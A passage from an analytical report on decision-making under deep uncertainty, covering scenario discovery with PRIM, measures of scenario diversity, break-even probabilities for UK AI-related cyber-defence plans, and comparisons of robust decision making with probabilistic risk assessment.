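Ten thousand model runs are too many to discuss, as were the 1,024 futures that the cyber-defence official began with. Scenario discovery searches the runs for simple conditions under which a plan fails, and those conditions become the scenarios. Analysts at RAND developed this method in the early 2000s as an alternative to writing scenarios first and testing plans against them later. Another approach looks for the futures that differ most from one another, regardless of how any plan performs in them.

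### Finding the box

Suppose the official tests the $6 billion cyber programme in 25 futures, which combine five levels of annual losses with five shares of losses prevented. The programme fails in any future where it prevents less than $6 billion in losses.

| Share prevented | $50bn | $60bn | $70bn | $80bn | $90bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 7% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
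| 9% | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| 11% | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| 13% | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |

To find such a pattern among many factors, analysts use an algorithm that looks for a "box", a range of values for one or more factors that contains many failures and little else. They usually use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes how PRIM starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly peels off the thin slice whose removal most improves the box. PRIM then tries pasting slices back on. The method is "patient" because each slice is small, often about 5% of the runs. In this small example, a slice has to be a whole row or column.

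Two measures describe how good a box is:

coverage = failing runs inside the box ÷ all failing runs

density = failing runs inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Twelve of the 25 runs fail. If each peel is the one that raises density most, PRIM produces this sequence:

| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 25 | 12 | 100% | 48% |
| Share of 11% or less | 20 | 12 | 100% | 60% |
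| Share of 9% or less | 15 | 11 | 92% | 73% |
| Share of 7% or less | 10 | 9 | 75% | 90% |
| Share of 7% or less, losses of $80bn or less | 8 | 8 | 67% | 100% |

After the first peel, each gain in density reduces coverage. A planner who wants a reliable warning sign would choose a box near the bottom of the table, or one near the top if they are more afraid of overlooking failures. The fourth box is a reasonable compromise. It needs only one condition, which the official could turn into a story about criminals who adapt so quickly that the new defences stop little of what they do. Attackers also generally outpace defenders in GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario.

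The third measure of a box is interpretability, or how easily people can understand and use it. Researchers have no agreed formula for this, so they count the boxes and the factors each one restricts. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice from Peter Schwartz, the former Shell planner, to use at most three or four boxes with two or three uncertainties in each.

PRIM can also overfit by restricting a factor because of a chance pattern in the runs. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) recommends a statistical test of every restriction. In the last box of the table, all eight runs fail. Without the limit on losses, the failure rate would be 90%, and eight runs would all fail by chance about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so the official should drop that limit. Without the limit on the share prevented, the failure rate would be 55%, and eight runs would all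 fail by chance less than 1% of the time, so that limit should stay. Losses do matter to the programme, as the first table shows, but a box of eight runs is too small to prove it.

### Boxes, trees and slanted cuts

The main alternative to PRIM is a decision-tree method called CART, which keeps splitting the runs in two until each group contains mostly failures or mostly successes. It needs less judgement from the analyst but tends to produce many boxes. Ter Horst and colleagues compared the two on 10,000 artificial runs whose failures filled a known shape with blurred edges. When the shape was a tilted rectangle, PRIM found one box with 79% coverage and 80% density, while CART needed three boxes for 70% coverage and 86% density. A newer kind of tree, which can cut at an angle, reached 80% coverage and 84% density with two regions.

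The angled cuts scored slightly better than PRIM but are hard to explain, because each condition is a weighted sum of several factors. A minister can discuss a future in which defences stop less than 7% of losses far more easily than one in which 0.6 times economic growth minus 0.4 times the fuel price falls below some number. Ter Horst and colleagues concluded that PRIM is still the best choice. Their comparison favours PRIM a little, because they picked its boxes by hand from many candidates while CART produced only one result, but analysts normally use PRIM this way. They also tested only two factors at a time, far fewer than a model of AI progress would have.

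Such a model might also be slow to run. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) suggests using active learning, in which an algorithm chooses each new run where more data would help most. For the cyber programme, that would mean running more futures near the line between success and failure and few far from it.

### What counts as failure

Before an algorithm can start, someone has to decide which runs to mark as failures. This is easy when the only measure is money. If the official also cares about days without water or power, they could combine the measures into a single score. Suppose each measure is scored from 0 to 10 and the programme fails when the average is below 5. A future that scores 9 for money and 2 for essential services would average 5.5 and pass, so no box would contain it.

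Shortridge and Guikema (2016), in *Scenario Discovery with Multiple Criteria*, studied this problem in the Lake Tana basin in Ethiopia, where changes in the climate and environment could harm several planned water projects. They found that the failure scenarios could change with the method used to combine the criteria, and that a single score could hide which kind of performance had failed. Searching for failures on each measure separately gave clearer information about what to improve. But it also produces more boxes, so an official with four measures and two boxes for each would be back to eight scenarios.

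### Choosing futures that differ

An analyst can measure the diversity of a set of scenarios without knowing anything about the plan. For example, three yes-or-no questions could define the scenarios: whether AI progress is fast, whether attackers gain more from it than defenders, and whether one company controls the best systems. The possible answers give eight futures, labeled 000 to 111, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The distance between two futures is the number of questions on which they differ.

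Suppose planners want four of the eight scenarios. If they choose 000, 011, 101 and 110, every pair differs on two questions. If they choose 000, 001, 010 and 011, the first digit is always 0, so they would never test the plan against fast progress.

Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, measure the diversity of a whole set with a formula that includes both the average distance and the smallest:

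*D* = *w* × (average distance between pairs) + (1 − *w*) × (smallest distance between any pair)

The weight *w* is the planner's choice. With *w* at one half, the sets score as follows:

| Set | Average distance | Smallest distance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 000, 000, 111, 111 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Average distance alone is not enough to pick the scenarios. The set in the last row has the same average distance as the best set, but it contains only two different futures, each listed twice.

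The best set still leaves out 111, the future in which AI advances quickly, attackers benefit most and one company controls the technology. A plan that fails only when all three happen together will pass all four tests. Testing it against 111, 100, 010 and 001 would reveal the failure. The two sets are equally diverse, so planners also need to know where the plan is weak to choose between them.

Choosing scenarios only because the programme fails in them also works poorly. An official who picked four failing runs from the cyber table might take the first four in the top row, which all describe a programme that prevents 5% of losses.

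### Combining the two

Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues were the first to combine the two principles in one method. They applied it to plans for infrastructure that could withstand climate change in Africa's Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. They introduced the selection criteria one at a time to examine how each influenced the choice of scenarios, and concluded that combining the principles could make the selection systematic and transparent.

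Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, used the same measure of diversity to choose four scenarios from 2,500 runs. Their case is an imaginary town that earns money by releasing phosphorus into a lake, which may suffer irreversible damage if the pollution passes a threshold. They judged each run by four outcomes: peak pollution, economic benefit, how often policy changed abruptly, and how reliably the lake stayed below the threshold. They kept the 206 runs in which all four outcomes were worse than the median. Those runs could form about 73 million sets of four, and a computer checked every set to find the most diverse.

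As a check, Eker and Kwakkel also used PRIM to look for the conditions behind the 206 bad runs. It found a box with 98.5% coverage and 65% density, meaning it held about 203 of the bad runs and roughly 110 others. The four selected scenarios were consistent with what a planner could have picked from that box. But the box only gives a range of futures, so someone still has to choose particular ones, and the diversity step replaces that arbitrary choice with a rule. The step also selected one fairly mild scenario, with low pollution and a good economic return by the standards of the group, which a planner looking for the worst cases would probably have skipped.

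It is less certain that the extra work leads to better plans. Eker and Kwakkel searched for good pollution policies under each of the four scenarios and tested the results in 1,000 new futures. On most measures, many of these policies held up better than policies designed for a single reference scenario. When they repeated the search with four randomly picked scenarios, the resulting policies had different trade-offs, but some also did very well, and some from the carefully chosen scenarios did worse. This evidence supports designing for several scenarios more clearly than it supports choosing them by formula, although the comparison used only one imaginary lake and one random set of scenarios.

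### Measuring the UK scenarios

PRIM needs a simulation model, and no model yet connects AI progress to the harms that most worry planners. Planners can still choose a diverse set of scenarios, because that requires only scores. GO-Science scored its five 2026 scenarios from 1 to 5 on six critical uncertainties, so planners can measure how far apart two scenarios are by adding up the differences in their scores. For example, Transformation Economy and Take-Off differ by 2 points for capability, 1 for distribution, 3 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for labour displacement and 0 for global cooperation, which makes a distance of 8 out of a maximum of 24.

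| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | | | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | | | | 8 |

Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair. In both, control of the best AI is concentrated, job losses are heavy, and countries cooperate little. Slow Burn and Take-Off are the furthest apart. Straight-line distance, which gives more weight to large differences, gives the same closest and furthest pairs.

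The average distance is 11.6. The maximum for five scenarios on these scales is 14.4, but reaching it would require at least two scenarios at each end of every scale, which could force some incoherent stories into the set. The selected scenarios also reach both ends of all six scales, so they avoid what *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) calls conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual. The paper found that the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were less diverse than they could have been.

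The calculation is more informative for departments that use only part of the set. With *w* at one half, the three scenarios that the Department of Health and Social Care kept (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) have a diversity of 9.3, tied for the lowest of the ten possible sets of three. The most diverse set, at 12.3, is Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, which includes one scenario from each of GO-Science's three paths for AI progress. Replacing Transformation Economy with Open Frontier would have made the department's test much broader, but Open Frontier did not fit the department's assumption of advanced AI.

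Distances can also show which futures a set of scenarios has missed. Beath (2025), writing about climate scenarios, argues that since nobody can create every conceivable scenario, researchers should look for plausible gaps. Setting each of the six UK scores to either 1 or 5 gives 64 futures. Three of them are 11 points from the nearest scenario, and the rest are closer. One of the three makes little sense, because weak AI that few people use displaces a great many workers. The other two differ only in who has access to the best systems. In both, AI is extremely capable and unsafe, but countries cooperate, people make limited use of it, and few workers lose their jobs.

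A future with high capability and low adoption is coherent, since governments might see how dangerous the technology is and agree to hold it back. Defence planners should probably consider it, because attackers might steal or copy systems that the public never uses. GO-Science generally assumed that higher capability would lead to wider adoption, and none of its scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more scores below 4 for adoption. It acknowledges, however, that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is tightly restricted or legal and cultural barriers persist.

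### Newer searches

Maximising the distance between scenarios can leave out outcomes that experts consider important. The most diverse set of three UK scenarios, for instance, omits Transformation Economy, the only scenario with the lowest score for distribution. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) prevents this by requiring every value of every factor to appear in at least one scenario.

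In their method, experts first rate how well each pair of values fits together, from −3 to 3. A combination's consistency is the average rating of its pairs. In an example about a Finnish electricity company, six factors with three or four values each make 1,728 combinations. A computer keeps the most consistent ones, then finds the smallest group that includes every value. If several groups are equally small, it picks the one whose least consistent scenario has the highest consistency. A single bad pair eliminates a combination in GO-Science's and CFG's consistency checks, but here good pairs can make up for it. Seeve and Vilkkumaa used the method to develop scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

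*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer to search directly for sets of scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. Comprehensive roughly means that the set represents the full range of what the model can do. The paper compares this approach with the two-axis grid, generic story types and grouping similar model runs, using Schelling's segregation model, in which simulated residents move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Steinmann's thesis, *Quantifying Resilience under Deep Uncertainty* (2024), reports that the search equalled or beat the other methods on each criterion and did best overall. This is partly because the search optimised for those criteria and the other methods did not. The result shows that grids can be improved on, but not that planners would make better decisions with the new scenarios.

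In *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025) also aim for diversity and plausibility, but they build their scenario sets from an approximate probability distribution. Planners who turned to scenarios because they could not agree on probabilities may be reluctant to reintroduce them at this stage.

### How many are enough?

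Most planners settle on three to five scenarios because people find it hard to compare more, but a particular problem may need a different number.

The diversity formula cannot determine how many scenarios to use, because removing one often raises the score by leaving the others further apart on average. The five UK scenarios together score 9.8, the four without Transformation Economy score 10.6, and Slow Burn and Take-Off alone score 17. The formula is therefore useful only for comparing sets of the same size. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) examined six major sets and found them fairly diverse. It also describes a trade-off: a larger set can cover more possible futures but may be repetitive.

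Counting combinations gives a firmer minimum number of scenarios. With six factors that can each be high or low, two scenarios are enough to include every value, one with every factor high and one with every factor low. But those two scenarios leave out high capability together with low security. Planners need six scenarios, one more than GO-Science wrote, to include every pair of values from different factors. They need at least eight to include every combination of three values, because three two-valued factors make eight combinations. Planners can skip pairs whose values contradict each other, but a set of four or five scenarios will usually miss some consistent pairs.

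In scenario discovery, analysts instead add boxes until they contain nearly all the failures. In the cyber example, the box for shares of 7% or less misses three failures. A second box, with shares of 9% or 11% and losses of $60 billion or less, contains all three and only one success. The official could therefore describe every failure with two scenarios, one in which defences hardly work and another in which they work moderately well but there is too little crime to justify the cost. These scenarios apply only to this plan. As Eker and Kwakkel point out, different policies can have very different weaknesses, so a cheaper or larger programme would need its own search.

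### The axes come first

All of these methods depend on which factors someone chose to include, and PRIM can find a condition only if the analyst varied it. Suppose the official had assumed that the programme always prevents 9% of losses. Only the middle row of the first table would remain, and PRIM would find that the programme fails when losses are $60 billion or less. That box would have 100% coverage and density, because these scores measure how well a box describes the runs, not whether the runs included the right uncertainties. The official would write a scenario about low crime and never learn that the greater danger is a programme that doesn't work.

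Measures of diversity have the same weakness, and the choice of axes also implicitly sets how much each concern counts. For example, scoring labour displacement separately from adoption gives AI's effects on work more influence over the distances between scenarios. Without displacement, Slow Burn and Open Frontier are 7 points apart, as are Transformation Economy and Take-Off. For an official who cares only about capability and security, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are 1 point apart, so they test a cyber-defence plan in almost the same way.

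Planners can check how much this matters by removing each factor in turn and repeating the calculation. In the UK set, Transformation Economy and Take-Off remain the only closest pair after removing either capability or security. They tie with the pair Slow Burn and Open Frontier after removing either distribution or labour displacement. Without adoption, the closest pair is Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, and without global cooperation it is Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. A planner who wants to drop one of two similar scenarios should first decide which factors the plan depends on.

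## When do the two approaches recommend different plans?

Analysts can study the same problem with the same evidence and still recommend different plans. Users of integrated risk assessment weight each future by its probability, while users of RDM look for plans that perform well across many futures, likely or not. *Risk assessment under deep uncertainty* (Shortridge, Aven and Guikema, 2017) applies three methods, including RDM, to one invented problem and finds that their implications for the decision are not always consistent. *Robust Water Resources Management Under Climatic and Environmental Uncertainty* (Shortridge, 2016) gives the full calculations from an earlier version of the study.

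### One floodwall, three methods

A riverside city must decide whether to upgrade an old floodwall. If the wall fails in a flood, the city loses everything on the floodplain, worth $500 million to $600 million. An upgrade would cost about $45 million, and the new wall would hold in 99% of floods. The city wants the lowest total cost over 30 years, but it doesn't know how often floods will come, how likely the old wall is to fail, how much property will be at risk or what the builders will charge.

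The analysts first used ordinary probabilities, assuming one flood every 50 years on average and a 15% chance that the old wall would fail in a flood. The expected cost was $53 million without the upgrade and $48 million with it. Without the upgrade, the city had a 91% chance of paying nothing and a 9% chance of losing more than $500 million. The analysts then added "uncertainty factors", for which they rated each assumption on how well the evidence supports it and how much the result depends on it. They rated the evidence for the 50-year figure as weak because climate models give different projections of future rainfall.

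The second method, probability bounds, replaces single figures with ranges. Floods might come every 20 to 200 years, and the old wall might fail in 10% to 20% of them. The expected cost of doing nothing is then between $7 million and $182 million, compared with $37 million to $64 million for the upgrade. These ranges overlap, so the upgrade isn't certain to be cheaper. Shortridge thought many decision-makers would still buy it after seeing the ranges, because doing nothing could cost so much more.

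For RDM, the analysts generated 10,000 futures from similar ranges. Doing nothing was cheaper than upgrading the wall in 95% of them. Scenario discovery picked out the futures in which floods come more often than every 83 years and the old wall fails in more than 11% of floods. This group included 60% of the futures in which the upgrade was cheaper, but the upgrade was cheaper in only 9% of the group. An official who saw these results might decide to keep the old wall. Shortridge warns against reading the 95% as a probability and points out that the count doesn't reflect how large the losses are.

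The count is also misleading because each run depended partly on whether a flood happened to occur. Most cities with a weak wall will get through 30 years without a disaster, just as most homeowners would save money by not buying fire insurance. If the analysts had treated flood frequency and wall strength as the uncertain conditions, and averaged over luck within each future, the upgrade would have been cheaper in about 17% of futures.

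Luck doesn't explain the whole disagreement, however. If a flood comes every *T* years, the city can expect 30/*T* floods in 30 years. With $550 million of property at risk, cutting the chance of failure from 15% to 1% saves, on average:

(30/*T*) × 0.14 × $550 million = $2,310 million/*T*

The upgrade therefore pays for itself if *T* is below about 51 years. The probabilistic analysis assumed 50, so a slightly lower flood risk would have reversed its recommendation. The RDM futures used values of *T* up to 200 years, most of them well above the break-even point. Even on average across those futures, doing nothing costs less than upgrading, at roughly $32 million against $47 million. Much of the apparent conflict between the methods therefore comes from different assumptions about floods.

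The methods also suggested different research. The uncertainty factors pointed to rainfall and building prices, while RDM pointed to flood frequency and the strength of the old wall. In the RDM analysis, building prices hardly mattered. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, list several other comparisons, including one in which RDM and economic optimisation gave different results.

### Break-even probabilities for the UK plans

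A break-even point can also help the UK government choose between its three plans for AI-enabled attacks. The losses from waiting were £1 billion under slow progress, £10 billion under continued progress and £60 billion under take-off. In the same three scenarios, the losses were £4 billion, £7 billion and £20 billion for the response team, and £12 billion, £12 billion and £13 billion for the full programme.

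Let *q* be the probability of take-off, and suppose that planners split the remaining probability 70 to 30 between slow and continued progress. The expected losses are:

Wait: (1 − *q*)(0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10) + 60*q* = 3.7 + 56.3*q*

Response team: (1 − *q*)(0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 7) + 20*q* = 4.9 + 15.1*q*

Full programme: (1 − *q*)(0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 12) + 13*q* = 12 + *q*

Waiting and the response team have the same expected loss when 3.7 + 56.3*q* = 4.9 + 15.1*q*. This gives 41.2*q* = 1.2, so *q* is about 2.9%. The team and the full programme have the same expected loss when 4.9 + 15.1*q* = 12 + *q*. This gives 14.1*q* = 7.1, so *q* is about 50%. Waiting is best when *q* is below about 2.9%, the full programme is best when it is above about 50%, and the response team is best in between.

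| Probability of take-off | Wait | Response team | Full programme | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.0 | Wait |
| 5% | 6.5 | 5.7 | 12.1 | Response team |
| 20% | 15.0 | 7.9 | 12.2 | Response team |
| 45% | 29.0 | 11.7 | 12.5 | Response team |
| 60% | 37.5 | 14.0 | 12.6 | Full programme |

Two planners who put the probability of take-off at 5% and 45% should both choose the response team, despite their large disagreement. A planner who puts it at 1% should wait instead, even though that estimate is much closer to 5%. If the true probability is 1%, choosing the team rather than waiting adds only £0.8 billion to the expected loss.

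The planners don't have to agree on the 70–30 split either. If slow progress is certain whenever there is no take-off, the lower break-even point rises to 7%. If continued progress is certain instead, the upper one falls to about 42%. Anyone who puts the probability of take-off between 7% and 41% should therefore choose the team, whatever they think about the other two scenarios.

RDM and an expected-loss calculation recommend different plans when *q*, the probability of take-off, is below 2.9% or above 50%. Minimax regret selects the response team, which also has the lowest expected loss between those values. Minimax loss selects the full programme, so an official who follows that rule is spending as if take-off were at least as likely as not, perhaps without realising it.

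Real forecasters might still disagree about the plan. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 spans the upper break-even point. The median expert in the LEAP survey gave a roughly 20% chance that AI will meet a somewhat lower bar by 2039, so the same expert's figure for the next few years could be below 3%. The response team would be a cheap compromise. Even someone who thinks take-off is impossible would expect it to cost only £1.2 billion more than waiting, and someone who puts the chance of take-off at 65% would expect it to cost about £2.1 billion more than the full programme.

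### The case for leaving probabilities out

The World Bank paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) argues for postponing or avoiding such calculations. It bases the "agree on decisions" approach on three claims about probabilities.

They begin by claiming that experts disagree and have no sound way to settle the matter. Climate change has no past equivalent from which to estimate frequencies, and climate models share flaws, so the spread between models doesn't measure the real uncertainty. AI forecasters have similar difficulties. But people who disagree about a probability can still agree on a plan unless their estimates fall on different sides of a break-even point. Probability ranges can also be hard to defend. Shortridge cites an objection that people who know too little to choose a probability may know even less about its upper and lower bounds.

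The second claim is that numbers look more precise than they are. Kalra and colleagues work through a plan to protect New Orleans from category 5 hurricanes, the strongest kind, at a cost of about $20 billion. With one set of assumptions, the expected benefit is $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on how much the analyst discounts future benefits. If such storms become five times as frequent over the century and the damage is three times as large, the benefit is $4.8 billion or $46 billion. An official who saw only the first pair of figures would reject the plan without learning that different assumptions could reverse that conclusion.

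That is a good argument against reporting a single estimate, but analysts can report a range, as they did for the floodwall. Numerical forecasts can also be checked for overconfidence. Kalra and colleagues describe a survey in which US economists gave ranges that should have contained the next year's economic growth 90% of the time. Growth fell outside the range in six of 18 years, rather than the expected two or so. Nobody could have discovered the economists' overconfidence if they had only called several growth rates plausible.

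Finally, Kalra and colleagues claim that disputes over probabilities block action, because people fight for the assumptions that favour their own plan. The Southern California water agency's experience gives this claim some support, since its new plan won over customers who doubted climate change. But the same people can also fight over how to define failure or which futures to consider. A ministry, for example, might leave slow AI progress off the list.

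Kalra and colleagues also return to likelihood at the end. Once planners know which conditions make a plan fail, they are supposed to ask whether those conditions are likely enough to justify a different plan. The argument therefore supports delaying the discussion of probabilities until planners know which ones matter, which is a weaker conclusion than that planners can do without probabilities.

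### The case for estimating anyway

Risk modellers such as Touzet and colleagues reply that planners can't settle trade-offs from scenarios alone, without at least a rough estimate. The full programme costs the UK government £8 billion more than the response team under slow progress, £5 billion more under continued progress, and £7 billion less in a take-off. Officials could study each scenario in detail and still not know whether to pay for the larger programme.

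Touzet and colleagues add that analysts can attach a confidence level to each numerical estimate. They acknowledge that people tend to give numbers, especially precise ones, too much weight, and that a numerical estimate isn't necessarily more accurate than a verbal one.

Their reply is convincing about the trade-off, but the government can make it without a full risk model, by judging only whether take-off is more or less likely than about 50%. It also needs reliable estimates of the losses, because these determine the break-even points. If losses in a take-off under the response-team plan were £30 billion instead of £20 billion, the upper break-even point would fall from 50% to 29%. Research on how well a small team could expand might therefore be more useful than another survey of when AGI will arrive.

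Planners who average the losses over the three scenarios are giving each a probability of one third, even if they meant to avoid probabilities. The average loss is £10.3 billion for the response team, £12.3 billion for the full programme and £23.7 billion for waiting, so they would choose the response team. If an analyst then splits take-off into two scenarios, one in which an American company builds the system and one in which a Chinese company does, with the same losses in both, take-off's total probability rises to one half. The average loss becomes £12.75 billion for the response team and £12.5 billion for the full programme, so the planners would switch to the full programme without having learned anything new about AI.

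Kalra and colleagues use equal weights themselves. In a forest management example, two plans have the same maximum regret across four scenarios, so the paper compares their average regret, calling equal probabilities "a defensible assumption" when planners have no other information. But *A subjective Bayesian framework for synthesizing deep uncertainties*, a study of climate risks, warns that treating all projections as equally likely can underestimate risks and hide deep uncertainty.

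Minimax regret avoids this problem because adding a copy of a scenario doesn't change any plan's largest regret. But it recommends the same plan whether the chance of take-off is 1% or 90%, so a government that relied on it would be ignoring any evidence it had about that chance.

### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

Philosophers have examined RDM's satisficing rule under the name robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as a standard of rational choice for cases where people can't sensibly maximise expected value. The paper recommends choosing the option that is good enough in the widest set of circumstances.

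Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether choosing the plan that works in "the widest set" of futures implicitly relies on probabilities. Suppose one plan works in 800 of 1,000 futures and another works in 600. Preferring the first because it works in more futures gives the same ranking as assigning each future a probability of 1 in 1,000 and choosing the plan most likely to succeed. Researchers who reject probabilities because the evidence can't support them would then be relying on an especially crude set of probabilities.

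Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible defence against the charge that RDM brings in probabilities "via the back door". Planners could count probability distributions instead of futures, and prefer the plan whose expected result is acceptable under the largest share of them. If the evidence doesn't support any single distribution, then the distributions aren't rival answers of which exactly one is correct, and the share isn't a probability. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. It also doesn't help the usual form of RDM, which counts futures, because exactly one future will happen, and they find the charge harder to escape there.

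They also ask why planners should settle for a good enough result instead of looking for the plan that is best under the most distributions. Their answer comes from voting theory. If every value of *q* from 0% to 100% had one vote in the UK decision and voted for the plan with the lowest expected loss, the full programme would narrowly win with 50% of the vote, against 47% for the response team and 3% for waiting.

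Then a second ministry proposes its own version of the full programme, which would lose £12.6 billion under slow or continued progress and £12.8 billion in a take-off. The two versions are almost the same, so they split the vote, with about 25% each, and the response team wins. Elections where each voter picks one candidate have this flaw. Under approval voting, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so a similar rival doesn't take votes away. Robust satisficing works the same way. If an expected loss of £10 billion or less is acceptable, the response team gets 34% approval, waiting gets 11% and both versions of the full programme get none.

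This defence works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. RDM analysts usually define it by regret, so adding a plan that nobody would choose can change the winner, as the emergency mobilisation did. RDM's developers argue that regret measures how foolish a plan will look in hindsight, which decision-makers care about. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to the danger that an irrelevant option will change the result, so they recommend a fixed threshold.

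They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If every available plan ended in the same disaster, each would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be catastrophic. Neither measure could help a planner choose between those plans. A fixed threshold would at least show that all of them had failed and that the government needed a new one. But the preferred plan would still depend on the threshold, since at £15 billion the full programme is acceptable for every value of *q* and beats the response team.

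Mogensen and Thorstad leave the matter open, since approval voting may be better than the usual system without being the best one available. Some RDM researchers also deny that their method is meant to select a plan at all. Helgeson's central distinction in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) is between choosing from a table of plans, futures and outcomes and building that table. Decision theorists usually start with a complete table, while methods such as RDM mainly help people build one by finding which differences between futures matter and which plans are missing.

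One of Helgeson's examples concerns the reservoirs that supply Boston. Planners wanted to meet the full demand for water in 95% of years. Analysts started by working out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would cause the existing system to miss that target, rather than with a detailed climate forecast. This divided all possible climates into two groups, "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then had to estimate only the probability of crossing the boundary between them.

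That estimate is easier to defend than a detailed forecast, but the simple division hides differences within each group. "Too Dry" includes both a system that meets demand in 90% of years and one that does so in 30%. The UK table has the same weakness, because its single column for take-off includes both futures in which defenders almost keep up and futures in which they lose control entirely. Helgeson also notes that grouping futures by how one plan performs may make the groups less suitable for judging rival plans. Analysts can reduce this bias by repeating the grouping for each serious option.

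### Matching the method to the decision

Kalra and colleagues compare two crops, one with a steady yield in any weather and one that yields more in normal weather but fails otherwise. A farmer with insurance or savings can plant the second crop and accept some bad years, but a farmer who would be ruined by a few bad harvests should plant the first. An AI company choosing between two fraud filters is like the insured farmer, since it can recover from a mistake. A government preparing for an attack that could disable its hospitals is closer to the farmer who could be ruined. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, in *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, likewise match the method to a project's lifetime, cost and vulnerability.

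| | Integrated risk assessment | RDM | Break-even analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Steps from hazard to harm, with probabilities and losses | Plans, ranges of conditions and a simulation model | A few plans and scenarios, with a loss for each combination |
| Output | Expected harm and the chance of extreme harm | Conditions in which a plan fails | Probabilities at which the best plan changes |
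| Data needs | Records or expert estimates for every step | Plausible ranges and evidence for the model's equations | Rough estimates of losses |
| Main cost | Experts' time | Building the model and revising plans with officials | A workshop and simple arithmetic |
| Suitable AI decisions | Which safeguard to add against a known type of cyberattack | How to design a long-term programme when the pace of AI is disputed | Which of a few national preparedness plans to fund |

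The cost of each approach depends on which estimates or models already exist. SaferAI's expert panel took a lot of work, but analysts can reuse its estimates for each new AI system. Kalra and colleagues say that methods such as RDM don't have to cost more than traditional analysis. That is plausible for a water agency that already has a model of its reservoirs, but a government planning for advanced AI would have to build a model first.

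Some analysts have combined the approaches. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a RAND comparison of carbon taxes and clean-technology subsidies in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert also mapped which policy was best at different probabilities. One axis was the chance of severe climate damage, and the other was the chance that the economy would depart from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Using both policies together was best when both probabilities were moderate or high. Readers could use the map to find the best policy given their own probabilities, without first having to agree on them.

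According to Kalra and colleagues, the planners of London's flood defences instead began by comparing the costs and benefits of each option under the most likely rise in sea level. They then repeated the comparison under other climate scenarios to find the points at which a different option became better. This approach gives officials a familiar recommendation and shows how far conditions would have to change before it was wrong. But it can miss plans that are second best under the central forecast and much better under other scenarios, unless the planners carry those plans into the second stage.

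Shortridge suggests using scenario discovery first and then asking experts only about the conditions it finds. For the US cyber-defence programme, the most useful box contained futures in which the programme prevents at most 7% of losses. The official could ask a panel how likely that is instead of asking for a full forecast of AI progress and crime. The panel's estimate would still be uncertain, but the experts could base it on how quickly criminals got around earlier defences.

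A larger study could use SaferAI's network for the steps that experts can estimate, such as the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds at a given level of AI ability. Analysts would run the network separately for each level, without assigning probabilities to the levels, and include the effects of each plan. They could then calculate how likely rapid progress would have to be to justify the cost of a larger programme. Experts who disagree about that probability would know whether their disagreement affects the budget.

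## How does each approach handle surprise?

The break-even calculations for the UK government's three plans assume that the future will resemble slow progress, continued progress or take-off. If something else happens, even a correct calculation can lead to the wrong plan. Lempert treats this as normal in planning, where both experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised".

Surprises differ in how close the planners came to anticipating them. A dismissed event is on the planners' list, but they consider it too unlikely to prepare for. An out-of-range value occurs when a factor they considered goes beyond the limits they expected. For example, the US official might assume annual cybercrime losses will never exceed $93 billion, but they reach $150 billion. An unlisted factor is something nobody thought to include.

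| Surprise | Integrated risk assessment | RDM |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed event | Can catch it if analysts keep the event in the model with a small probability and its full loss | Can catch it if analysts include it among the futures, however unlikely it seems |
| Out-of-range value | Can catch it if the probability distribution extends far enough | Can catch it if the tested range is wide enough |
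| Unlisted factor | Can set money aside for it, but can't show which plan would cope best | Can't test it, but may favour plans that can change course |

An event that one official considered and dismissed may never have occurred to another. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks beyond its two-year horizon and risks assessed as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Someone who reads only the finished assessment can't tell whether officials rejected a missing risk or never thought of it.

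### The wrong pandemic

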